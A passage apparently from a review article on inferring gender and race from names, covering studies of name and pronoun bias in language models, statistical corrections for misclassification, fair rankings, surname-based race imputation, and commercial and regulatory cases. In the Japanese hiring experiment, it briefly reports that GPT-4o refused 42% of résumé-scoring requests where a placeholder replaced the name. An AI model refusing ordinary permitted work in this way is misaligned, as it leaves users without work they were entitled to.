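The descriptions mattered in all eight cases, while the name, title and pronouns mattered in only four. A study that changes all of these at once will therefore overstate the effect of the name. This experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the name from that of the title and pronouns.

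In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) rewrote 60 American résumés in the standard Japanese format, gave every candidate the surname Sato, and varied only the given name. They used 12 men's and 12 women's names whose final sound and character strongly indicate gender. Five models scored each candidate from 1 to 10, and women's overall scores were 0.16 points higher on average. Relative to its variability, the difference was largest for GPT-4o, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. It was not significant for Llama 3.3 70B. Women scored higher for every job tested, from secretary to finance manager.

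One explanation is that developers, using human feedback to counter the history of favouring men in training text, may have steered models too far the other way. Hoffstedde and colleagues note that the Western commercial models showed the largest effects, which fits this explanation, but five models that differ in many ways can't establish it. Overcorrection alone also doesn't explain why men still do better on pay. One possibility, which these experiments don't test, is that rejecting a woman resembles the discrimination that developers train models to avoid, while offering her a slightly lower salary doesn't, so models still reproduce the pattern in real salaries.

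In the Japanese experiment, an instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no significant difference. Removing the name necessarily eliminated the gap, because the man's and the woman's versions were then identical. The test would be more informative with résumés that contain other clues to gender. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests in which a privacy filter had replaced the name with a placeholder.

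### When a pronoun contradicts the name

A name is only indirect evidence of gender, so a pronoun in the text should normally override it. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, tested this with a benchmark called MISGENDERED+. Each item pairs a name with a pronoun, as in "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often." ("Xe" is a neopronoun, a newly coined alternative to "he" and "she".) The model then says whether, judging by the pronouns, the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. Tang and colleagues tested five models in July 2025. The table shows how often each gave the answer that matched the pronoun:

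| Model | Woman's name, "he" | Man's name, "she" | Woman's name, neopronoun | Man's name, neopronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.7% | 91.5% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 70.1% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 75.7% | 63.1% | 97.7% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.8% | 81.9% | 98.3% | 77.6% |

When the name and pronoun agreed, every model was right at least 90% of the time, so a conflict between them caused most of the errors. GPT-4o almost always followed the pronoun. Claude 4 Sonnet followed it only 42% of the time when a woman's name was paired with "he", but did well on the other combinations.

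The model may have scored low for reasons other than sticking to the name. The published results don't separate the two possible wrong answers, so when a woman's name appeared with "he", Claude may have answered non-binary instead of female. In a two-sentence text, "he" could also refer to someone else. And the answer key is based on pronouns, although some non-binary people use "he" or "she".

Models did better in another part of the benchmark, where the text states a person's pronouns and the model fills in a blank. GPT-4o got at least 95% right for every set of pronouns, including the neopronouns. In the original 2023 version of the test, models averaged about 76% for "he" and "she", 31% for "they" and 8% for neopronouns. DeepSeek-V3 got only 24% right for "they", probably because of the format of the task, since it also got only 21% right for "he", and a few worked examples raised its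 score for "they" to 99.7%.

### Adding gender to neutral text

Many texts give no pronoun, and *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when they rewrite such texts. A hundred English speakers wrote 640 short texts about someone identified by a name, a job, a title or a family relationship. In April 2025, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite each text, once as journalism and once to be funnier, and checked whether the person's gender had changed.

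If the original used "he" or "she", the models got the gender wrong less than 5% of the time. If it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gendered pronoun. In one text, the writer asks for Leslie's new address and repeats the name to avoid a pronoun, so a rewrite with "her" would count as an error. The additions followed stereotypes, and for ambiguous names and nouns the models chose "he" more often than "she". They added gender less often to people identified by name or job than to people identified by a title or family relationship.

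A model that adds "she" for Emily will usually be right, for the same reason that a lookup table will. But the original writer didn't state Emily's gender, and a reader of the rewritten text can't tell that the model guessed it.

Other words can also outweigh the name. One text describes Eli Thompson cooking dinner for "the husband". GPT-4o's version has Eli waiting for "her husband", apparently because the model treated having a husband as a sign that Eli is a woman.

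### Names that both sexes use

*Beyond Binary Gender Labels*, the 2024 study of names whose gender changes over time, also tested whether models recognise a shared name as shared. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* counts a name as neutral in a given year if each sex makes up at least 10% of its bearers. The models had to answer "male", "female" or "neutral" from the first name alone. On American names, they recognised these shares of the neutral ones:

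| Model | Neutral names labelled neutral | Men's names labelled male | Women's names labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 92% | 97% |
| Llama 3 | 13% | 95% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30% | 92% | 94% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53% | 65% | 86% |
| Llama 2 | 99.7% | 2% | 6% |

Llama 2's near-perfect score on neutral names is meaningless, because it called almost every name neutral. The other models mostly picked a gender. They did even worse on neutral names from France, of which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Haiku recognised between 7% and 14%.

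The definition of "neutral" partly explains this. A name that is 88% female counts as neutral, even though "female" is the best guess for any one person with that name. BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on names labelled by their rule, correctly identified 91% of the neutral American names. That training included many examples of where the cutoff lay, which the larger models had not been given. Giving the larger models five examples had mixed effects. On names whose label had changed over the years, GPT-3.5's score for neutral names rose from 32% to 44%, while Mixtral's fell from 32% to 17%.

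These models are now old, and there seems to be no comparable test of newer ones. When Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were tested as classifiers of Chinese names, they could answer "Unknown", but that answer describes what the model can tell about a name rather than how people use it, as "neutral" does.

### From forced choices to ordinary use

In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse reported 300,000 answers from small models that run on a local computer. They gave the models a sentence with a blank, such as "\_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and two names, and asked which name fitted best. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex in the United States in the 1980s and the 2010s. The abstract mentions six models, but the results cover five, and the version names of two of those differ between parts of the article.

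Bhetwal and colleagues then estimated how each feature of the names affected the choice. For one man's name and one woman's name that are otherwise alike, a simplified version of their model is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{second name})}{P(\text{first name})}=b+\beta d$$

Here $b$ measures the pull of the first position, and $d$ is 1 if the man's name comes second and −1 if the woman's does. A negative $\beta$ means that the model leans towards women's names. For Mistral, $b$ is −1.205 and $\beta$ is −0.790, so it picks a woman's name about 40% of the time when it comes second and a man's name only 12% of the time. Over both orders, it picks the woman's name in about 64% of pairs. The last column below repeats this calculation for each model:

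| Model | Odds of choosing the first name over the second | Man's name ($\beta$) | Older name | Woman's name chosen, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22.1 to 1 | −0.44 | +0.64 | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.5 to 1 | −0.49 | +0.32 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 to 1 | −0.25 | −0.07 | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.8 to 1 | −0.58 | +0.34 | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.3 to 1 | −0.79 | +0.34 | 64% |

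All five models tended to favour women's names. Bhetwal and colleagues conclude that gender bias was stronger than bias by age, popularity or race. That holds for four of the models, but in Phi-3.5 age had a larger effect. The order of the names mattered more than any of these features, and in Phi-3.5 it nearly hid the preference for women's names.

A model that picks women's names more often in this test doesn't necessarily favour women, since one of the sentences that drew more women's names than average was about a fight with a spouse. Bhetwal and colleagues call the test contrived and say that it measures associations more than harm. The test also forces the model to pick a name even if it has almost no preference, and people rarely ask a chatbot to choose between two strangers by name.

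The evidence from more ordinary requests is mixed. Van Koevering and Field based their requests on real conversations with chatbots and found that the gender of the sign-off name had no detectable effect on the length, vocabulary or readability of the letters. Requests with more hedges and more "we" did produce plainer and less formal writing. The name may not have mattered because the model was helping the named person rather than judging them. The researchers also measured style and not, for example, how strongly a cover letter praised its author.

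Changing a person's gender in a prompt can alter a model's answers without favouring either gender overall. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tests how five models rank the urgency of emergency patients. With Gemini 3 Flash, changing only the word for the patient's gender altered 19.2% of the rankings, but the changes favoured neither sex. Changing the name as well altered only 11.7%, perhaps because the name and the gender word then agreed. Some changes could also be random. When Keita and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for job suggestions twice with an identical prompt, the two lists differed about as much as the lists for a man and a woman.

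Small average differences in scores can matter when an employer applies a cutoff. Suppose a firm interviews everyone who scores at least 7, and 20% of candidates would score 6 before any effect of their name. If having a woman's name adds a point for one woman in six, as in the Japanese experiment, about 3 more women in every 100 get an interview. If almost nobody scores 6, the same bias has almost no effect on who gets an interview. Simple tests can also understate bias. Keita and colleagues cite Sorokovikova and colleagues (2025), who found negligible bias in models' answers to benchmark questions but pronounced bias in their advice on salary negotiation.

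## What inferred gender does to statistics and fairness measures

Most studies that infer gender publish percentages or averages, such as the share of women among authors or the gap between men's and women's pay, rather than individual labels. A percentage can be accurate even if some labels are wrong, because a woman counted as a man cancels out a man counted as a woman. But the errors rarely cancel exactly, so a tool that labels most people correctly can still produce a misleading figure.

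### The apparent share of women

Gender API labelled 87.7% of the women in the marathon test as women, and 4.7% of the men, according to *Performance of name-to-gender inference*. Suppose it makes errors at the same rates among the authors in a scientific field. The share of authors it labels as women will then be

$$q=tp+f(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the true share of women, $t$ is the share of women the tool labels as women, and $f$ is the share of men it labels as women.

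| True share of women | Apparent share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 28% | 28% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 80% | 71% |

In a field with few women, there are many men to mislabel, so more men are labelled as women than women as men. In an evenly split field, the reverse is true. The errors cancel when women's share of the field is $p=f/(1-t+f)$, which is about 28% for these rates. Gender API would therefore overstate women's share in fields below that level and understate it in fields above it.

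It would also understate change. If a field went from 20% to 50% women, the measured gain would be 25 percentage points instead of 30, because every difference shrinks by the factor $t-f$, here 0.83.

A researcher who knows $t$ and $f$ can reverse the calculation:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

For an apparent share of 46.2%, this gives (0.462 − 0.047) / 0.83, or 50%. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) describes this correction, which statisticians call "adjusted classify and count". The correction assumes that women's names are as easy to recognise in the new field as in the test, and likewise for men's names, but the share of women may differ.

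That assumption fails for the marathon runners themselves. Gender API was wrong about 18.6% of the Asian runners and mislabelled more women than men. If women made up half of these runners, the published figures imply that the tool labelled about 73% of the women and 10% of the men as women, so the group would appear to be 41% women. Applying the correction with the whole sample's rates raises this only to 44%. The tool was wrong about only 2.4% of the European runners. If those errors cancelled out, an evenly split European group would correctly appear to be 50% women, but the correction would raise that to 55%.

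Two groups that are each half women appear to differ by 9 points before the correction and by 10 points after it, because dividing by 0.83 enlarges every difference, including false ones. A researcher comparing countries needs separate error rates for each country.

The division also enlarges random error. If a tool labels 50% of women and 25% of men as women, a one-point error in $q$ becomes a four-point error in $p$. If the two rates are equal, the labels contain no information about gender and the formula divides by zero.

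### Labels, probabilities and exclusions

Researchers can estimate the share of women in a list of names by labeling each name female or male and counting the labels. They can also add up the probabilities, so that someone whose name is 60% likely to belong to a woman counts as 0.6 of a woman, or drop the uncertain names and count the rest.

The best method depends on the field, as an invented example shows. Suppose 85% of women have a typical woman's name, 12% have a shared name and 3% have a typical man's name. Among men, 3% have a typical woman's name, 8% have a shared name and 89% have a typical man's name. The researcher's name table comes from a population that is half women, so 60% of the people in it with a shared name are women.

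| Method | Field that is half women | Field that is 20% women |
|---|---|---|
| Assign everyone the likelier label | 54% | 28% |
| Add up the probabilities | 50% | 26% |
| Drop the shared names | 49% | 21% |

Adding up probabilities gives exactly the right answer for the evenly split field, because it has the same make-up as the population behind the table. In the other field, men outnumber women four to one, so only 27% of the people with shared names are women, not 60%. Using the table's probabilities there pulls the estimate towards the population they came from. A researcher could adjust them for the share of women in the field, but that share is what the researcher is trying to estimate. The researcher can instead start with a guess, recalculate the probabilities and repeat until the estimate stops changing.

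Dropping the shared names works well here partly by luck. In the field that is 20% women, it removes 12% of the women but only 8% of the men, which offsets part of the error from men labelled as women.

Tables used to infer race have the same problem with their source population. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* uses given names from US mortgage applications, which over-represent White and Asian people, so it rescales each group's counts to match the census.

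In a real sample, dropping uncertain names made the estimated share of men less accurate. Van Buskirk and colleagues, in *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification*, estimated that 73.2% of the language-technology researchers they labelled were men, close to the recorded 72.7%. When they kept only strongly gendered names with enough records, the estimate rose to 74.5%, because women were less likely to have such names.

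### Comparing men and women

Mislabelling usually makes two groups look more alike. Suppose a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, and an auditor infers the applicants' gender with Gender API. If half the applicants are women and the marathon error rates apply, about 5% of the people labelled women are men, and 11% of those labelled men are women. The auditor would then measure a gap of 8.4 points instead of the real 10, provided that the errors are unrelated to approval.

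Pipal and colleagues measured such distortions for race, which North Carolina voters report when they register. They compared the voters' answers with labels from pyethnicity, a program that infers race from full names, and from Claude Haiku 4.5, which left about half of the voters unlabelled. They chose a sample with equal numbers of Black and White voters.

| Source of the race data | Black share of the sample | Lead of Black over White voters in Democratic registration | How much older White voters were than Black voters |
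|---|---|---|---|
| Voters' own answers | 25.0% | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| pyethnicity, labels | 22.2% | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
| pyethnicity, probabilities | 24.7% | 20.6 points | 3.3 years |
| Claude Haiku, labels only | 9.7% | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
| BIRDiE | 22.3% | 54.1 points | 4.9 years |

Adding up pyethnicity's probabilities gave almost exactly the right share of Black voters but a very poor estimate of the registration gap. A voter with a 60% chance of being Black contributes to both groups' averages, which brings those averages closer together.

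Claude Haiku's labels more than doubled the age gap. Pipal and colleagues knew every voter's race, so they could split this error into two parts. They calculated the true gap among only the voters Haiku had labelled. The difference between that gap and the true gap among all voters is the error due to selection, and the rest is due to mislabelling. Selection accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 years of error. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger than average. Reweighting the labelled voters by race can't fix this, because the selection happened within each race.

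BIRDiE, a statistical method for estimating racial disparities, gave the most accurate estimates for party registration. It starts with the probability that a person is of each race, based on their surname and address, then uses the outcome itself to refine it. For example, if a voter is registered as a Democrat, the estimated probability that they are Black goes up. The method assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Pipal and colleagues say that no validated method of this kind exists for gender, so researchers who use inferred gender should check their results against people whose gender they know.

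### Checking a random sample

In *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026) compared inferred gender with recorded gender for 3,271 taxpayers in a study of Stockholm incomes in 1920. They hid the recorded gender and had a simple model infer it from first names. The model was right for 81% of the taxpayers but labelled nearly a third of the women as men.

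With the recorded genders, the pay gap was 0.822 log points, meaning women typically earned about 44% as much as men. With the inferred genders, it was 0.713 log points, or about 49%.

The error rates alone are not enough to predict this result. If the mislabelled women had earned the same as other women, the gap would have shrunk much further, to about 0.56. The mislabelled women must have earned more than the women the model labelled correctly, so names and incomes were related even among women, perhaps because both varied with social class.

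Johansen and colleagues then corrected the estimate with the recorded gender of 326 people chosen at random, about 10% of the sample. Their method for pay gaps is more complicated, but the idea is easy to see for a simple share. If $\hat{y}_i$ is 1 when the tool labels person $i$ a woman and $y_i$ is 1 when that person is a woman, the corrected share is

$$\hat{p}=\frac{1}{N-n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{N}\hat{y}_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i-y_i)$$

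where $N$ is the number of people and the first $n$ are the ones checked. Suppose the tool labels 46% of the unchecked people as women. In a random sample of 500, it labels 230 as women, but 250 are. It undercounts women by 4 points in the sample, so the researcher adds 4 points and gets 50%.

This avoids using error rates measured on marathon runners, because the checked people come from the same data as everyone else. The estimate is right on average however poor the tool is, but a poor tool makes the estimate less precise.

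For Stockholm, the corrected gap was 0.814, very close to the true figure. The 326 checked people alone would also have given an unbiased estimate, but adding the inferred labels narrowed the margin of error by 36%. Without those labels, the researchers would have needed about 800 checked people to get the same precision.

The sample has to be random. Johansen and colleagues could look people up in a register, but a researcher studying living authors has to ask them, and many won't answer. If the people who reply have more recognisable names than those who don't, the correction will be too small.

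### Rankings meant to be fair

The errors matter more directly when software uses the labels to decide who appears first. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested a re-ranking algorithm that LinkedIn developed for recruiters' searches. The algorithm reorders a list ranked by score so that each group's share near the top roughly matches its share of the whole list. If 30% of the candidates are women, at least three of the first ten must be women.

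A wrong label can make this rule fail. If the algorithm labels a high-scoring man called Andrea as a woman, he fills one of the three places, and the list passes the check with only two women in its first ten. The rule also does nothing for a woman labelled as a man.

Ghosh and colleagues first simulated lists with 1,000 invented people per group, varying label accuracy from 10% to 100% and repeating each simulation 100 times. The rankings became fairer as the labels became more accurate, but with poor labels some re-ranked lists were less fair than the originals.

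They then used three real lists: 3,251 chess players, 3,308 founders of US start-ups and 1,115 equestrian athletes. The people listed had reported their own gender, and three paid annotators judged race from each photograph. For each list, they compared the original order, a re-ranking with these labels, and re-rankings with inferred labels. Three of the re-rankings with inferred labels each paired Genderize for gender with a different name-based tool for race, and a fourth used a face-recognition program for both.

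One measure was attention. The top result got 1.5% of a viewer's attention, each later result got slightly less, and results after the 300th got almost none. A fair list would give the average member of every group the same amount of attention.

On the chess list, Ghosh and colleagues found that re-ranking with inferred labels was much less fair than re-ranking with the correct ones. With one of the race tools, it was less fair than not re-ranking at all. That version labelled several high-scoring Asian men as women, so the algorithm did less to move women up, and women got less attention than in the original list.

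A few errors can seriously harm a small group. Among the founders, the tools labelled five people as Hispanic men, but all five were White or Asian men, so Hispanic men gained nothing from the places meant for them. One tool mislabelled three high-scoring Black men, and the algorithm compensated for their apparent absence by moving two low-scoring Black men almost to the top.

The inferred labels worked better on the equestrian list, where they produced rankings closer to the correct re-ranking than to the original, although Asian men were still disadvantaged in most versions. In every test, the re-rankings kept high scorers near the top almost equally well, so a company that monitored only the quality of its results wouldn't notice that the fairness rule had failed.

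The groups combined gender and race, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm gender errors would do by themselves. Gender errors would probably do less harm on lists of mostly Western names, where Genderize is more accurate than the race tools. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use inferred demographics in such algorithms unless the inferences are extremely accurate. They also considered an algorithm that allows for uncertainty, but it would be fair only on average over many lists, so the list for a particular job could still be unfair.

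Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) later proposed a method for improving fair rankings when the group labels contain errors, according to *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025).

Jaenich and colleagues studied how to measure the unfairness of a ranking without knowing the group of anyone in it. Error rates for inferring groups may differ between the people a search returns and the whole database, so they run the same search on a separate set of people whose groups are known and estimate the error rates from those results.

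They tested this with 97 searches of Wikipedia articles, using a classifier that read the articles, not just names. For gender, the unfairness score was off by 0.014 on average when they counted labels without correction and by 0.011 with their best method, a difference that could be due to chance. A method closer to the formula for $p$ above did slightly worse than no correction, at 0.016, probably because there were too few known cases to estimate the error rates well. The best method helped more with attributes that were harder to classify.

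### Surnames and marriage

Most surnames reveal almost nothing about gender. But women change their surnames at marriage far more often than men do, so inferring any trait from surnames can be less accurate for women.

Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, measured this for race in six southern US states whose voter files record it. The files cover more than 38 million voters. The standard method combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the neighbourhood, and the version here also uses the first name. The table shows how often its most probable race matched the voter's own answer:

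| Race | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |

This method will probably classify an Asian woman as White if she marries a White man called Miller and takes his name. To find such couples, Dasanaike paired men and women of similar age at the same address. About 13% of Asian women shared the surname of a partner of another race. Excluding these women roughly halves the accuracy gap between Asian men and women, from 9.6 to 4.9 points.

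North Carolina's older voter files allow a more direct test because they contain women's previous surnames. Among Asian women who now shared a surname with a partner of another race, the method was right for 13.5% with the new surname and 40.1% with the old one. For Hispanic women, the figures were 10.9% and 50.6%. Among women with a partner of their own race, the method was slightly less accurate with the old surname, so older surnames are not more informative in general.

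These errors also affect political estimates, because the misclassified women differ in party registration from other women of the same race. Among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, 35% of those with a White partner were Democrats, compared with 52% of those with an Asian partner. If the method counts many Asian women with White partners as White, Asian women as a whole will look more Democratic than they are.

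Dasanaike derives the resulting bias for estimates in which each woman counts in proportion to her probability of belonging to the group. The calculation can be written in two steps:

$$w=\frac{(1-m)\,a_o}{(1-m)\,a_o+m\,a_m},\qquad \text{bias}=\bigl[w-(1-m)\bigr]\,\delta$$

Here $m$ is the share of the group's women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The method gives these women an average probability $a_m$ of belonging to their own race, and the group's other women an average of $a_o$. The last term, $\delta$, is the average outcome for the other women minus the average for those with such a surname.

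The first step gives $w$, the share of the total weight that goes to the other women. The second compares it with $1-m$, their actual share of the group. If $m$ is 0.13, $a_o$ is 0.60 and $a_m$ is 0.15, the other women make up 87% of the group but get about 96% of the weight, an excess of 9.4 points. If they are also 15 points more Democratic than the rest, the estimate for the whole group is too high by 0.094 × 15, or 1.4 points. The bias disappears if nobody takes such a surname, if the surname doesn't affect the probabilities, or if the two sets of women have the same politics.

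For Asian women in the three states that record party, the formula predicts a bias of 1.6 points. It predicts 0.7 points in New York but between 3.0 and 4.1 in states such as Montana and Maine, where a larger share of Asian women marry men of another race. Surveys include few Asian women in those states, so researchers studying them depend more on voter files.

The formula leaves out women of other races whom the method wrongly counts as Asian, and understates the problem for BIRDiE. BIRDiE's estimate of the gap between Asian women and men in Democratic registration was 9.4 points, but the true gap was 5.2. BIRDiE did well on the gap between Black and White voters, but its assumption fails here because a married woman's surname carries information about her husband, and so about her politics.

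One remedy is to recover the woman's maiden name, which many women in the American South keep as a middle name. In North Carolina, 42% of women who shared a partner's surname had a middle name that looked like a surname, compared with 12% of the men in those couples. Most of the women's surname-like middle names are therefore probably maiden names, though some must be family names given at birth.

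When Dasanaike used the maiden name wherever the files revealed one, BIRDiE's error in the gap between Asian women and men fell from 4.2 to 2.8 points. Also ignoring the shared surname when no maiden name was available reduced the error to 1.2 points. But this second step discards useful evidence about women who married within their group, and it made the estimated gender gap in turnout among Black voters less accurate.

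The correction can change a published finding. Dasanaike repeated an earlier study of turnout in US congressional districts and found that Asian women's turnout exceeded Asian men's by 1.1 points with current surnames and 4.2 points after the correction. In states with self-reported race, the corrected gap was 3.8 points and the true gap was 3.7.

In Lebanon the remedy is the opposite, because married women keep their surnames but the state moves their registration to their husband's home district. For women registered under another religious sect, a method that used both name and district identified their own sect 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the name alone.

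### Should researchers infer gender at all?

Van Buskirk and colleagues defend inferring gender from names in studies of large groups. They accept that it misgenders some people, but point to hundreds of studies, many about inequality, that would have been infeasible without it. They argue that researchers who infer gender should make their method and data open to inspection. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* also calls asking people the best method, but describes automated inference as unavoidable in large studies of historical publications. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* makes the same case for measuring the diversity of British research.

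The results above support this defence for large differences in samples of mostly Western names. On a set of academic authors, Van Buskirk and colleagues' tool mislabelled 5.2% of the women and 4.0% of the men. At those rates, a field that is 50% women would appear to be 49% women, and one that is 20% women would appear to be 22%. Errors of that size can't hide a four-to-one ratio of men to women, but they could easily hide a one-point rise over a few years or a difference between China and Germany, or make one appear where none exists.

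*Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues, 2026) shows how careful researchers can reduce the errors. The researchers studied who is central and who is marginal in the co-author network of 5,670 US computer science professors. They accepted a name-based label only above 75% confidence, or 85% for East Asian names, and had students judge the other professors' gender from photographs. The labels matched the answers of 98% of the 811 professors who stated their gender in a survey. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds to fit the same answers.

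Gautam and colleagues reject inferring gender from names on grounds of validity and ethics. They argue that nobody can know the error rate for a new group without asking its members, and that results without that check shouldn't be taken seriously. They write that giving everyone with a name shared across genders the majority label causes systematic error, while leaving those people out changes the sample. They accept studies of what a language model associates with a name, but not findings about real people based solely on their names.

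Their argument about validity is well supported. The correction formula fails when researchers take its error rates from a different population, and both majority labels and exclusions distorted the estimates in the examples above. But their conclusion is stricter than validity requires. In Stockholm, checking one person in ten removed almost all of the bias, so a sound estimate doesn't require asking everyone.

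The ethical objection remains after such a correction, because the tool has still guessed the gender of the other 90%. The Stockholm study suggests that these guesses improved precision about as much as checking another 470 people would have. A researcher could ask those additional people instead if they are easy to reach. The case for inference is stronger when the people being studied are dead or number in the millions, because asking more of them may be impossible.

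Lockhart and colleagues take a position between these, urging caution and recommending five principles for responsible use. Their greater tolerance for estimates about whole groups makes ethical sense, but such estimates can still be inaccurate. In the marathon data, Gender API's labels understated the share of women by about 4 percentage points in the whole sample but about 9 among Asian runners. Many studies of inequality are about such subgroups.

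The statistical objections have much less force when researchers use names to study how other people perceive someone, as Lockhart and colleagues also accept. If the question is whether reviewers treat authors with women's names differently, the relevant gender is the one reviewers perceive, and correcting the labels with the authors' self-reported gender would be a mistake. Ghosh and colleagues cite Airbnb, which deliberately uses perceived demographics to look for discrimination by hosts.

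None of the corrections makes a two-label tool useful for estimating the share of non-binary people. The tool never labels anyone non-binary, so $\hat{y}_i$ is always zero in the formula for a checked sample, and the estimate is the share of non-binary people among those who were asked. If that share is 1%, a sample of 326 will contain about three non-binary people, and inferring the gender of another million people would not improve the estimate.

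## Names in deployed systems and in privacy law

In a note to *Language Matters*, its report on the wording that companies and applicants use, LinkedIn said that the gender data behind much of the report "is inferred on the basis of first name" and covers only men and women. It added that members were beginning to state their gender themselves.

### What platforms disclose and what users can control

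LinkedIn has considered other uses for members' gender. *Inferring Gender For Members Of A Social Network Service* (Ramesh, 2014), a LinkedIn patent application, describes a system that infers a member's gender from information on the site and then acts on it. LinkedIn may have applied for the patent without building the system. Its use of gender in advertising is better documented, though only by outside guides. Guideflow's *How to turn off using gender data for ads on LinkedIn* lists gender under "Activity and inferred data" in the advertising settings, where members can turn off its use for ads.

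According to Guideflow, the switch only controls advertising. A member who uses it may still appear as a man or a woman in LinkedIn's statistics. Leaving the gender field blank doesn't prevent the inference either, because it requires only a first name.

Other organisations publish LinkedIn's figures without this background. *LinkedIn data*, a methods note on the OECD's AI policy website, reports that women made up 26.7% of members who work in AI and have AI engineering skills in 2023, up from 24.9% in 2016. The note defines skills and migration rates in detail but doesn't explain how LinkedIn assigned gender. If LinkedIn used first names in 2016 and partly used members' own answers in 2023, the change of method could account for some of this small rise.

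Outside vendors also supply the gender of LinkedIn members, and LinkedIn's switch presumably doesn't apply to them. Audiense's *How to understand the sociodemographics tab of my DI LinkedIn report* says that the company infers gender from profile information. According to Waalaxy's *How do I use Mr or Mrs in an automated message*, customers can get the gender of the people they want to contact, so that automated messages can begin with "Mr" or "Mrs". First names are a likely source in both cases, but neither description confirms this.

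Hu and colleagues at Yahoo built their name model specifically for users who had not given their gender. They explain that the share of such users will grow because many internet companies no longer require gender at registration. They wanted to infer gender partly to check whether content recommendations treated men and women fairly. Yahoo already had a model that guessed gender from what people read and clicked on, even when they had not logged in. The name model raised the ranking score from about 0.80 to 0.94, where random guessing scores 0.5.

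Hu and colleagues write that their research followed the company's privacy policy and respected users' privacy controls. But they built the model to fill in the gender field for users who had left it blank. Some of these users may not have cared about the question, while others may have refused to answer or found that neither option fitted. Because the model can only choose between the same two options, its accuracy among users who declared a gender probably overstates its accuracy among those who didn't.

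### Genderify

Genderify was a commercial service that guessed gender from a name, username or email address. Its makers launched it in July 2020 and promoted it to businesses for analytics and dividing up marketing lists, according to Synced's *AI-Powered ‘Genderify’ Platform Shut Down After Bias-Based Backlash* (2020). Within about a week, people were posting its mistakes on social media, and the company shut it down.

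The best-known example is in The Verge's *Service that uses AI to identify gender based on names* (2020). Genderify gave "Meghan Smith" a 60.4% chance of being female and "Dr. Meghan Smith" a 24.1% chance. Only the title had changed, so it must have multiplied the odds that she was a man by 4.8.

That is a large effect, but it reversed the label only because the first estimate was so uncertain. If Genderify had started at 99% female, as a good table of American names might, the same multiplication would have left Meghan at about 95%. The program therefore seems to have had poor data on a common woman's name and to have given too much weight to the title. Outsiders could not tell whether it had learned that most doctors are men or had misread "Dr." as part of the name.

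The Register reported that Genderify also gave its own chief operating officer, a woman named Arevik Gasparyan, a 91% chance of being a man. Neither example shows how often the service was wrong, because people share the most striking results rather than the correct ones. They also don't show that any customer acted on a wrong label. A spokesperson told The Register that several companies had been offering similar technology for six years. This was a poor defence of Genderify's results, but the practice did continue after Genderify shut down.

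### Hiring tools in Britain

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited providers of AI recruitment tools. This later investigation gives better evidence because the auditors interviewed the companies' staff and read their design documents. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that several providers had predicted candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, and added the predictions to the candidates' records.

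Most of these providers seem to have wanted the labels for bias checks, but one used them for search filters. It had built a large database of potential candidates from public networking sites and data vendors, and inferred their gender and ethnicity from names and other profile information. Recruiters could then include or exclude people by these traits. The ICO considered this unlikely to be fair or lawful. A woman could be missing from a search for women because she was mislabelled, or from other searches because the recruiter had filtered women out.

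Candidates often didn't know about the inference and couldn't see the result. One provider's privacy policy referred them to the recruiters' policies, which referred them back to the provider's. The ICO told providers to inform people and to collect accurate information instead of guessing.

The companies had agreed to the audits, and the ICO did not name them or count how many inferred gender. The findings therefore show that some commercial hiring tools infer gender, but not how common this is. The audits also excluded generative AI, so they don't cover recruiters who paste CVs into a chatbot.

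### From a partner's name to sexual orientation

Once a company has inferred someone's gender, it can use that to infer something else. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, dealt with such a chain of inferences in 2022, in case C-184/20. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including their partner's name, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The director of an environmental organisation had not filed one, and when the commission found him in breach, he argued that publication would invade his privacy and that of the people he had to name.

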